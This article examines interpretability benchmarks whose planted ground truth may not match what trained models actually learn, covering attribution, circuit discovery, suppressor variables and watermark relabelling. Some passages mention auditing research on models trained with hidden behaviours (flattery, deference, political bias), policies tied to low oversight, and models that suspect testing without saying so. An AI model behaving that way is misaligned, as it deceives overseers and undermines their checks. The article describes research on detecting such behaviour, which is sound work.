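# When Planted Ground Truth for Interpretability Benchmarks Is Itself Mistaken

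## What is planted ground truth, and how can it be wrong?

Planted ground truth is a mechanism, or an important input feature, that a benchmark's designer builds into a model's data, training or weights and then treats as known. Researchers use it to test explanation methods, which aim to show why a neural network gave a particular output or how it works inside. If the designer knows what the model does, researchers can check whether an explanation is correct.

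The reference explanation is the one that the designer treats as correct and scores methods against. The actual mechanism is what the trained model uses to produce its output, whether or not the designer intended it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses the actual mechanism as its standard, so the right answer consists of the features that influence the prediction, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation. A benchmark with planted ground truth gives sound scores when the reference explanation describes the actual mechanism. It often does, but the designer controls only the planting, so someone has to check what the model learned from it.

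### Why explanation methods are hard to test

An ordinary network gets its weights from gradient descent, which adjusts a very large set of numbers step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting program, and nobody can simply read it off the numbers. The examples do not determine the program either, because they pair inputs with correct outputs without showing how to get from one to the other. A network that recognises cars may use the shape of the car body or the highway in the background. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that nothing in ordinary training stops the network from using only the highway if highways and cars appear together in the data.

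A researcher with an explanation in hand therefore has little to hold it against. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complain that research on explainable AI generally lacks the ground truth that makes benchmarks objective elsewhere in machine learning, and that developers fill the gap with criteria chosen to suit their own methods. Human judgement is a poor stand-in, because an explanation that looks sensible to a doctor may describe the doctor's reasons and not the network's. Plausible explanations are also easy to come by. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects results in which several families of method produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing at all. (The title recalls a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people,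 and found "active" regions with the standard analysis of the time.)

The difficulty is worst where the tools would be most useful. For example, Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, a question with no independently known answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives this as a reason to build proxy tests, whose questions have the same form as the real ones but have clear answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise says the field lacks a wider suite of networks with known explanations.

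Such benchmarks test four main kinds of method. An attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to the output; for an image, the scores form a map of the pixels that mattered. Circuit discovery looks for a circuit, a subgraph of the network's components and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct the first one's activations (the intermediate values it computes) as a sum of a few learned directions, which researchers interpret as the model's features. Auditing is the search for hidden or unintended behaviours in a language model, using any tools that help. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 such behaviours each. They had an AI investigator examine the models with various tools, and counted a success when any of its ten final guesses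 matched the planted behaviour.

This work repeatedly uses two operations, ablation and interchange intervention. In ablation, researchers replace an internal activation to see whether the output changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs (mean ablation) or the activation's value on another input (resample ablation). An interchange intervention makes the same swap as resample ablation but checks for a specific output. The researcher runs the model on a base input while setting a chosen component to the value it takes on a source input. If the component carries the answer to a sub-question, as an explanation claims, the output should be exactly what follows from combining the source's answer to that sub-question with everything else in the base. An interchange intervention can therefore test whether a component carries the information the explanation assigns to it, rather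 than just whether the component matters, as ablation does.

### Where designers plant a mechanism

The simplest place to plant ground truth is the data. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays supplied by a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre sees many more cancer cases, and it adds a small timestamp to the top left corner of its images. The timestamp therefore predicts cancer, and a network may learn to rely on it. This correlation is accidental, but a benchmark designer creates one on purpose by adding a mark to the images of one class, and expects a good attribution method to highlight the mark.

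A designer can also plant ground truth by training a chosen behaviour directly into a model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to bring up submarines whenever the context was military. A model organism is a language model that researchers deliberately train to show a chosen behaviour so that they can study that behaviour or try to detect it. A backdoor is a related concept. It is a behaviour trained into a model so that a particular input pattern, called the trigger, sets it off.

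This method plants a behaviour but leaves open how the weights produce it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 models to answer yes or no according to randomly drawn decision trees over ten named fields, so that one model might answer yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk exceeds 70. They treat the fields and thresholds as ground truth, but state that they do not claim the models store their policies as trees.

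Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, build the mechanism directly into the weights. Tracr is a compiler that takes a short program and computes, without training, the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that runs it. One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". In the compiled transformer, one layer marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it is not. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions, then averages the marks. On the input x, a, c, x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Of the 14 numbers the model stores at each position, twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the running average, so the designer knows where each variable is stored.

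The remaining option lies between learning and compiling. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call it interchange intervention training. The designer writes down a small causal model of the task, assigns each of its variables to some part of the network, and performs matching interchange interventions on both. The training loss, the quantity that gradient descent lowers, adds up the disagreements:

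sum over all base inputs b and source inputs s of Loss( IntInv(C, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

Here C is the causal model, N is the network, V is a variable in C, and Π(V) is the part of N assigned to V. IntInv is the output under the intervention.

Their smallest example is a network that should compute "x₁ and x₂", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two internal units, h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. It is right on all four possible inputs. The causal model has one variable for x₁ and one for x₂, which the designer assigns to h₁ and h₂ respectively. One possible intervention runs the network on the base input (false, true) but sets h₁ to 0.45, its value on the source input (true, false). The same intervention on the causal model makes both variables true, so the causal model returns "true". The network computes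 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and returns "false". The two disagree in 6 of the 32 possible interventions, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. A single training update on the loss above raises it to 100%.

So a network can give the correct output on every possible input without containing the planted mechanism. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used a stricter form of this training to build *InterpBench*, a benchmark of 86 semi-synthetic transformers. These are trained by gradient descent with extra losses that push them to implement a chosen circuit.

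### Five ways the claim can fail

The simplest failure is that the model never learns what the designer tried to plant. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) needed ready-made models with hidden behaviours and screened 13 from AuditBench against two conditions set in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour more than half the time on prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than Qwen3-14B, the model it came from, with a lower confidence bound on the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven passed. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users, defer to their mistakes or favour Russian interests.

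Training may still have affected a model that fails this screen. The prompts may have missed the right context, and for a behaviour like flattery, the original model may already do much the same. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all their main models, built on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, showed their behaviours more strongly than the untrained original. But that test is easier to pass, and a benchmark user who scores a tool on finding the documented behaviour in one of the six failing models has only weak evidence that the model has it.

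A model may also learn the planted mechanism along with something else, in which case the reference explanation is true but incomplete. The X-ray network, for example, might use both the timestamp and the tumour. Gupta and colleagues found the equivalent in networks trained with the original loss of Geiger and colleagues, where intervening on components outside the planted circuit still changed the output. Training with that loss never intervenes on components that have no variable assigned to them, so it does not penalise them for affecting the output.

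Another failure is substitution, where the model behaves as planned for a different reason. Zhou and colleagues note that an X-ray network that classifies stamped images perfectly might ignore the timestamp and rely entirely on medical signs. Outputs alone can reveal that a model never learned the behaviour, but they can't reveal a substitution on inputs where the planted cue and the substitute agree. A designer who tests only on data generated the same way as the training data will see only such inputs.

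The case in which several mechanisms fit equally well is harder to pin down. It can arise when the data contain redundant evidence, meaning that two or more parts of an input are each enough for the correct answer, so a model may use any of them. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds whose designers had matched each animal to its own kind of background and expected a correct attribution to highlight only the background. A model trained on those images reached high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone and from both together, so the images did not justify the designers' expectation.

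Redundancy can also exist within a single trained network. If either of two pathways is enough to produce the output, ablating one leaves the output unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the ablated pathway does nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such overdetermination as a main reason why researchers can find incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. In these cases the reference explanation may be defensible, and the benchmark's mistake is to mark competing explanations wrong.

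The fifth failure is one of realism. The reference explanation correctly describes the test model, but the mechanism takes an unrealistic form, so results from that model may not apply to ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues observe that most weights and activations in a Tracr transformer are zero. Each variable also has its own direction, whereas ordinary networks seem to pack many features into shared directions. For language models, *The Model Organism Lottery* offers the clearest evidence. Szablewski and colleagues planted the same three harmless quirks by seven training methods and adjusted the training so that, within each family, the models showed their quirk about equally often. The success of interpretability tools still varied widely with the training method. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified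 the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the quirk from another model's outputs.

A model organism can also be unrealistic in cruder ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) says it should remain about as capable as the model it came from, because a model that has lost its general chat ability is little help in understanding capable, naturally trained ones.

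### What an error does to the scores

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 test models, and its reference explanation names the planted feature for each one but is wrong for 20. A perfectly faithful method names the actual mechanism every time, so it agrees with the reference on 80 models and scores 80%. A second method ignores the model, always names the planted feature, and scores 100%. Measured against the actual mechanisms, the first method would score 100% and the second 80%, so the benchmark has reversed their ranking.

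A less extreme version of the useless method can also outscore the faithful method, which scores 80. If it errs on a share f of the 80 sound models and names the planted feature on a share g of the 20 faulty ones, its score is 80(1 − f) + 20g, which exceeds 80 whenever g is larger than 4f. For example, a method that gets 10% of the sound models wrong overtakes the faithful method once it names the planted feature on more than 40% of the faulty ones. This is plausible because designers like to plant conspicuous things, such as watermarks and odd phrases, and a method biased towards whatever stands out will tend to name them whether or not the model uses them.

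Errors of this kind do less harm when no method is biased towards the planted feature. If every method fails to match the reference on the 20 faulty models, all scores shrink by the same factor and their ranking stays the same. The scores are still misleading, because the benchmark's errors cap them at 80% and the shortfall looks like a weakness of the methods.

The effect on a method's score depends on the kind of failure. If a model uses both the timestamp and the tumour, but the reference lists only the timestamp, a faithful method that names both has perfect recall (it found everything on the list) and a precision of one half (half of what it named is on the list). If the model uses only the tumour, a faithful method scores zero on both measures. If two mechanisms are equally good, the score depends on which one the method reports. If the model is unrealistic, the score is still correct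 but may not generalise to realistic models.

### Certainty against realism

A model trained in the ordinary way on data meant to encourage a mechanism will resemble the models people care about, but the designers cannot be sure that it learned that mechanism. The obvious response is to force the mechanism in. The designers then know much better what the model does, but ordinary training would probably not have produced such a model.

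Lindner and colleagues faced this trade-off when they tried to make compiled transformers more natural. They used gradient descent to compress the models' internal representations into fewer dimensions, and they describe the design choices as a balance between realism and "enforcing the ground truth computation". A compressed sorting program kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The compressed model appeared to have switched to a different encoding of the position each token should move to, so even this modest step towards realism made the compiler's labels inexact.

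Planting ground truth in data involves the same tradeoff. Zhou and colleagues keep each label with probability r, flip it otherwise, and then add a watermark according to the resulting label. With two classes, a model that ignores the watermark can expect an accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. At r = 0.5 that limit is 50%, so high accuracy on a large enough test set shows that the model uses the watermark. The designer can be nearly certain of this, but only by using a dataset in which the tumour carries no information about the diagnosis, which is not true of any hospital's data.

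Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they give up some realism for control. They argue that bad results are still informative, because a method that performs poorly in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to work in a real audit. Gupta and colleagues make much the same argument for their small transformers, and Lindner and colleagues call evaluation on compiled models "a minimum bar". On this view, passing these tests is much weaker evidence about a method than failing them.

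That is reasonable if the artificial model is the easier case, but *InterpBench* gives some reason to doubt that it is. Two of the circuit discovery methods tested there rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes inside the network. Both did clearly worse than a method that intervenes on connections directly. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until they matched the planted circuit perfectly. If that explains the gap, the gradient methods scored worse because of how the test models were made, and they might do better on an ordinary network.

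## Should an explanation be scored against the data or against the model?

Whether a reference explanation is mistaken depends on what it is meant to describe, and researchers disagree about that. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming, Benedict Clark and their colleagues in Berlin, who built the benchmarks XAI-TRIS and EXACT, count an input feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, the quantity the model has to predict. Others judge explanations against the mechanism the model actually uses, including any spurious features. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* takes this second approach and derives its references by intervening on the input of the trained model.

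Often the choice makes no difference. If a hospital timestamp predicts cancer in the training data and the model relies on it, the timestamp counts as important either way. The two scores differ when the model ignores an informative feature, such as the tumour in an image that also carries the timestamp, or when it depends on a feature that carries no information about the target. The second case has caused most of the argument.

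### A feature that helps without being informative

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example in which a doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast against instructions. Eating breakfast is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes, but it raises the glucose reading, so a good model needs breakfast as an input to subtract its effect.

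Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two inputs. The target z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x₁ = z + d is the target plus a disturbance d that is independent of z, and x₂ = d is the disturbance alone. The model x₁ − x₂ gives z exactly, although a model using only x₂ can do no better than guessing.

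Suppose z = 1 and d = 2. The inputs are then 3 and 2, and the model outputs 1. If x₂ were 4 and x₁ still 3, the model would output −1, correctly, because those inputs arise when z = −1 and d = 4. The output therefore depends on x₂. An explanation that names both inputs describes the model correctly, but the Berlin group would mark x₂ as a false positive, which gives the explanation a precision of one half. An explanation that names only x₁ is perfect by their standard but has a recall of one half when scored against the model, because it omits x₂, which the model needs to produce its answer.

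Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) call their requirement the "statistical association property" in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A method has this property if it gives nonzero importance scores only to features that are statistically dependent on the target. Many popular methods lack it. Wilming and colleagues worked out the scores for a noisier version of the two-input problem and found that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations, among others, all give x₂ a nonzero score. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't fix this, because the model's weight on x₂ can be more than twice its weight on x₁. The methods that gave x₂ exactly zero all use statistics of the data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the exact example the output equals z, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

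Ablation supports the opposite answer. If a researcher removes x₂ from the model, the output becomes z + d, and the mean squared error rises from zero to the average of d². Researchers commonly read such a drop in performance as proof that a feature matters, and they call an explanation "faithful" if removing the features it ranks highly causes large drops. Haufe and colleagues conclude that faithfulness tests have the same flaw as the methods they evaluate, but someone who wants to describe the model would say the test worked.

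Haufe and colleagues have a better argument, which concerns what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Suppose the disturbance grows from 2 to 5. Both inputs rise by 3, to 6 and 5, and the output stays at 1. The model responds to x₂ only when somebody changes x₂ and holds x₁ fixed. Changing the disturbance in the process that produced the data doesn't affect the output, because x₂ is in the model precisely to cancel the disturbance. Anyone who bases a reference on the model must therefore specify which intervention they mean.

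The same ambiguity arises within a single family of methods. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of the Shapley value. The Shapley value scores a feature by how much revealing its value changes the expected output, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. The interventional version breaks the correlations between features. If d averages zero, this version gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of −2, which add up to the output of 1. It computes these scores by evaluating the model on inputs such as (3, 0), which can never occur in this data.

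The observational version keeps the correlations. Suppose d follows a normal distribution with variance 4. Learning x₂ = 2 first leaves the expected output at 0, and then learning x₁ = 3 moves it to 1. In the other order, learning x₁ moves it to about 0.64, and learning x₂ adds the remaining 0.36. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.82 for x₁ and 0.18 for x₂. So even the version that Chen and colleagues call true to the data credits the suppressor, x₂, and fails the Berlin group's test.

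### How XAI-TRIS and EXACT score methods

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extends the argument to images. Each dataset has 40,000 grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which a network must classify four-block shapes, a T and an L, against a noisy background. Two tasks keep the shapes in fixed positions, with one adding them to the background and the other multiplying them with it. In a third task, the shapes' position and rotation vary between images. In the fourth, both shapes appear in every image, and the class depends on whether they shift the background in the same direction or in opposite directions. Each task uses three kinds of background (independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs), which makes twelve datasets. The reference explanation is always the set of pixels that belong to the shapes.

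Smoothing the noise creates suppressors because neighbouring pixels then share much of their noise. A pixel just outside a shape therefore indicates how much of the brightness inside the shape is background. A model can subtract that background, just as it subtracts x₂ above.

The benchmark tested 16 attribution methods on up to three types of network. Scores were usually lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. No method was best overall. For the moving shapes and the two-shape task with smoothed noise, a Laplace filter, which detects edges in an image without using any model, outperformed nearly all the attribution methods.

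These results support the claim that the methods often highlight uninformative pixels, but not that they misdescribe the networks. With fixed shapes added to the background, the linear classifier was 89.7% accurate on independent noise and 100% accurate on smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter in the smoothed images. We would expect this if the classifier used the surrounding pixels to cancel the noise, in which case even a method that described the classifier perfectly would lose points. The edge filter's success also fits this explanation, since a filter that doesn't use the network can score well only by finding the shapes.

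Clark and colleagues do allow for one mismatch between the mask and the model: a model might use only some of the pixels in a shape, and they write that an explanation showing this "must be considered equally correct". One of their metrics, importance mass accuracy, divides the importance inside the mask by the total importance in the image, so concentrating on part of a shape doesn't lower a method's score. They make no such allowance for a model that uses pixels outside the mask. In the two-input example, the metric would score the interventional Shapley values at 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6, although they describe the model's arithmetic exactly.

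*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype platform where researchers submit the code of an explanation method and it is ranked on a leaderboard. The platform supplies both the data and the trained models, so every method explains the same networks. The planned image datasets include XAI-TRIS, brain scans with artificial lesions of regular or irregular shape, and small images in which a conspicuous distractor overlaps the informative pattern.

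The description of EXACT says that a model "should ideally learn only patterns" from the planted distribution, so that explanations can be compared directly with the masks. It then acknowledges that trained models use suppressors in practice, but the evidence it cites is the explanations of those models. This is circular, because the platform was built to find out whether such explanations can be trusted. Intervening on the background pixels would settle whether the models use suppressors, without relying on any method under test.

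### Does a mask grade the method or the model?

If a heatmap doesn't match the mask, the method may have described the model badly, or the model may have relied on other parts of the input. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this the "blame problem" and argues that it affects references drawn from synthetic data as much as human judgement. He exempts references read off an interpretable model, such as the weights of a linear one. In the two-input example those weights are 1 and −1, so his exemption means scoring the explanation against them and attributing any mismatch to the explanation method.

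Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) used chest X-rays to demonstrate the problem in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*. They trained a network to recognise 14 conditions, then fine-tuned one version to produce heatmaps inside regions that radiologists had marked and another to produce them outside. All the heatmaps came from the same explanation method, Grad-CAM. The table gives each network's AUC (how well it separates positive from negative cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and its hit rate, which is how often the heatmap's peak fell inside the radiologists' region.

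| Condition | Network | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | tuned towards the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | tuned away from the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened central chest) | original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | tuned towards the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | tuned away from the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

A benchmark that used one of these networks would have rated Grad-CAM excellent or useless depending on the network chosen, and nobody could have detected this from the networks' accuracy. Baniecki and colleagues say that such comparisons primarily evaluate the model, but their experiment supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the hit rate depends on the model and the method together. The fine-tuning loss penalised the distance between the heatmap and the mask, so a network could lower the loss by changing its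 heatmaps without changing which parts of the X-ray it relied on. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the hit rate is due to the model and how much to the method.

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, generalize the objection. They call the belief in a single "true explanation" one of the field's fallacies, partly because an explanation that doesn't match an expert's mask may reveal bad behaviour by the model, which a developer would want to know about. They do accept such references in highly controlled settings.

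Some methods do badly by either standard. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. These networks used the mark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where it no longer predicted the class. Other networks, trained with the mark on half of each class, stayed at about 0.89. An attribution method that tracked either the data or the model should have separated the two groups clearly. Yet five methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance in both groups, and the difference in training explained at most 3% of the variation in these importance scores. Networks that had never seen the mark in training produced the same pattern. A network trained on the balanced images might still use the mark as a suppressor, so some of the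 importance could be legitimate, but the near-identical scores suggest that the methods mostly responded to how conspicuous the mark was.

### What the user wants to know

The Berlin group's main reply is that people usually ask for an explanation to find a disease marker, spot a confounded dataset or decide what to change in the world, rather than out of curiosity about a function, and that they take "important" to mean "informative". In the diabetes example, ordinary Shapley values associate a large breakfast with a lower probability of diabetes, because the breakfast could also explain a high glucose reading. This correctly describes how the prediction should change for a given reading, but it would badly mislead a patient who took it as advice.

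Chen and colleagues compared interventional and observational Shapley values on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, and replaced the top features with average values. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more, so it is the better guide for an applicant seeking a loan from a bank that uses the model. In the second, they used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The model had relied on only a few genes from each correlated group, but a biologist would want to find the others too.

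They conclude that the choice depends on the application, and that most uses of explainable AI call for explanations that are true to the model. Haufe and colleagues would dispute how often this is the case, but they also accept that an explanation can be correct in more than one sense. In their example, a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs the full list of features the model uses, including suppressors. A regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to applicants' sex needs more than that list, because the model may be exploiting the attribute or using it to remove its influence from other inputs.

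It is unclear how often the distinction matters outside constructed examples. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier paper from the Berlin group, says that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ between fields. Real suppressors are also unlikely to be completely uninformative. If x₂ contained even a small amount of z, the statistical association property would no longer forbid a method from crediting x₂, although the model would hardly change. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the right score is unclear in that case.

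A correct explanation also does not ensure that its reader learns the right thing. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports a user study in which participants saw which part of a time series an AI had used and then tried to predict its decisions. They did significantly worse when the explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. Even with fully correct explanations, only 14 of 51 participants could name the feature that decided the outcome.

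### Attempts at a formal definition

The statistical association property applies to one feature at a time, so it can't be a complete definition of importance. Suppose two inputs are independent coin flips and the target is 1 when they differ. Neither flip alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. The two-shape task in XAI-TRIS has this structure, and no single pixel is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues can count the shapes as important only because their definition also includes features associated with the target "by construction".

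Martin and Haufe try to repair this by bringing in causes. They define the importance of a feature X in the context of other features S as

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where Y is the target, E is an expected value, and do(S) means setting the features in S by hand, which cuts them off from their usual causes. They then average over contexts, as for an ordinary Shapley value. Once somebody has set the glucose reading by hand, breakfast no longer bears on diabetes, so it scores zero. If two coin flips cause the target, fixing one leaves the other decisive, and both receive credit.

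Under this definition, two benchmarks with identical data can have different reference explanations. The same coin-flip data could also arise if the target and the first flip were both random and the second input recorded whether they differed. The first flip would then be a suppressor and score zero. A network trained on either version could end up with the same weights, so no method that examines only the network and its data could satisfy both references. The designer of a synthetic dataset can supply the causal graph needed to choose between them, but a hospital often can't.

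Researchers who score explanations against the model have not settled on a single reference either. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and a model, and shows that existing measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these associations are causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

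*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) takes a middle position by scoring a feature's influence on the classifier using only inputs that the data distribution supports. The suppressor could still receive credit under this definition, because the inputs (3, 2) and (3, 4) both occur in the data, differ only in x₂ and lead to opposite outputs.

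Some researchers have instead built methods to meet the Berlin group's requirement. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) introduces PatternLocal, which extends Pattern to non-linear models. Haufe and colleagues report that it improves performance on non-linear benchmarks. A method like this should do worse on a benchmark whose correct answers include everything the model uses.

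### What each kind of benchmark may claim

A benchmark that takes its reference from the data-generating process, as XAI-TRIS does, can measure how well a method finds informative features when applied to the networks supplied. Its masks are correct for that purpose regardless of what the networks learned. But a low score doesn't show that a method is unfaithful unless someone has also shown that the network ignores the pixels outside the mask.

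Masks drawn by experts can only show how closely a particular network and explanation method, used together, agree with those experts. A hospital may want to know this before installing both, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform on another network.

A benchmark that takes its reference from the model can measure whether a method recovers the features the output depends on, provided it specifies the intervention that defines dependence. Those features may not reveal anything about the disease or the gene. The reference also has to be established separately for each trained network, since a network may not use a feature planted in the data.

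## Do models trained on synthetic images, text and tables use the planted feature?

Test accuracy cannot show that a model uses the planted feature, because any other cue that predicts the label equally well leads to the same answers. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a dataset of two images, one per class. The first image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge. The second had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The planted ground truth was both objects in each image, and the trained network classified both images correctly. Zhang and colleagues then split each image into two test images, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network classified both edge objects correctly but gave the same answer for both central objects, so its accuracy on the central objects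 was 50%.

They conclude that the network didn't use the central objects at all. The test doesn't quite prove this, because a central object could have shifted the network's score without changing its answer. But a benchmark built on the assumption that this network relied on both objects would have been wrong.

Training can favour one cue over another even when both predict the label perfectly. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies two cues by learned weights and adds the results. Both cues always point to the correct class, but one has strength 3 and the other strength 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its cue and to the remaining error, which is the same for both. If the weights start at zero, the stronger cue's weight is always three times the weaker cue's, so the stronger cue contributes nine times as much to the score (3 × 3 against 1 × 1). Once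 the score is high enough, the error is close to zero and the weights almost stop changing, with the weaker cue still supplying only a tenth of the score.

A designer can't easily tell which cue a network will find stronger. Zhou and colleagues warn that features people can easily tell apart may not be easy for a network to distinguish, and cite evidence that image networks are especially likely to rely on texture. Even a network that uses the intended object may use only part of it. For example, it could recognise a square by its corners, and a mask over the whole square would then include areas the network doesn't use.

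### How label reassignment forces a model to use a feature

Zhou and colleagues keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then alter part of each image to match its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. Because of the relabelling, a model can't reach high accuracy from the other cues alone.

Consider a network that ignores the watermark and identifies the original class correctly on a share q of the images. Its expected accuracy on the new labels is

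qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

because a correct identification matches the new label if the label was kept, and a mistake matches if it was flipped. Its highest possible value is the limit given earlier, r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. At r = 0.7, even a perfect bird expert would score only 70%. With more than two classes, the limit is the highest probability with which any original class receives any particular new label. Random reassignment among ten classes therefore limits such a network to 10%.

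A network could still beat the limit by luck on a finite test set. Zhou and colleagues bound the probability of this by

sum over n from ⌊pN⌋ to N of C(N, n) (p\*)ⁿ (1 − p\*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ

where N is the number of test images, p is the observed accuracy and p\* is the limit. Their image experiments used 200 test images per network. At r = 0.5, a network that ignores the watermark has a chance of roughly 10⁻⁴⁴ of reaching 95%. At r = 0.9 the chance can be as high as 0.8%, so a designer who trained a hundred such networks could expect about one to pass by luck.

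Accuracy above the limit proves only that the watermark affects some answers. If the area where the watermark can appear were blanked, the answers would depend only on the rest of the image, so the expected accuracy would be at most p\*. A network with accuracy p would therefore change its answer on at least a fraction p − p\* of the images. The table gives this minimum fraction for a network with 95% accuracy. Its last column gives a different bound, which Zhou and colleagues derive from Shapley values for a network with perfect accuracy.

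| r | Highest expected accuracy without the watermark | Smallest share of answers that depend on the watermark, at 95% accuracy | Smallest Shapley share for the watermark, at 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 25% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 5% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

At r = 0.5 the guarantee is about as strong as possible, since even a network that used only the watermark would be right half the time after blanking. At r = 0.9 it is weak, because a network could be wrong on half of the images in which the bird and the watermark disagree and still reach 95% accuracy.

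The Shapley bound divides the network's accuracy between the watermark and the original image. For a network with accuracy p, it gives the watermark a share of at least (2p − r − 0.5)/(2p − 1), which is 1.5 − r when accuracy is perfect. Zhou and colleagues treat attributions in this range as consistent with the Shapley axioms.

This range is a doubtful reference when r is above 0.5, because it describes the information in the data rather than how the network uses it. At r = 1, a network can classify every image from the bird alone, but the range still requires half the credit to go to the watermark. This happens because Zhou and colleagues define accuracy with only the watermark available by comparing the network's answer on one image with the label of another image that has the same watermark status. If the watermark always matches the label, this accuracy is perfect even when the network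 ignores the watermark. At r = 0.9, a perfect network follows the watermark even when the bird indicates a different label, so the bird never changes the network's answer, but the range allows a method to give the bird up to 40% of the credit.

The reference must also include areas where a watermark is missing. If positive images have a watermark at the top edge and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can classify an image as negative because the top edge has no watermark. An explanation that highlights the empty top edge may then be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore include every area that any of the alterations could affect. They say earlier benchmarks often omitted this possibility, and that some had a related problem with cut-out shapes, since a background with a dog-shaped hole still reveals the dog.

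They add that pixels outside the combined area cannot contribute to the high accuracy. That is true of those pixels on their own, but they could help as suppressor variables. One of the alterations dims the centre of the image, and a network might judge whether the centre is unusually dark by comparing it with its surroundings. A faithful method would then give some credit to the surroundings and score lower as a result.

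### How attribution methods scored on these models

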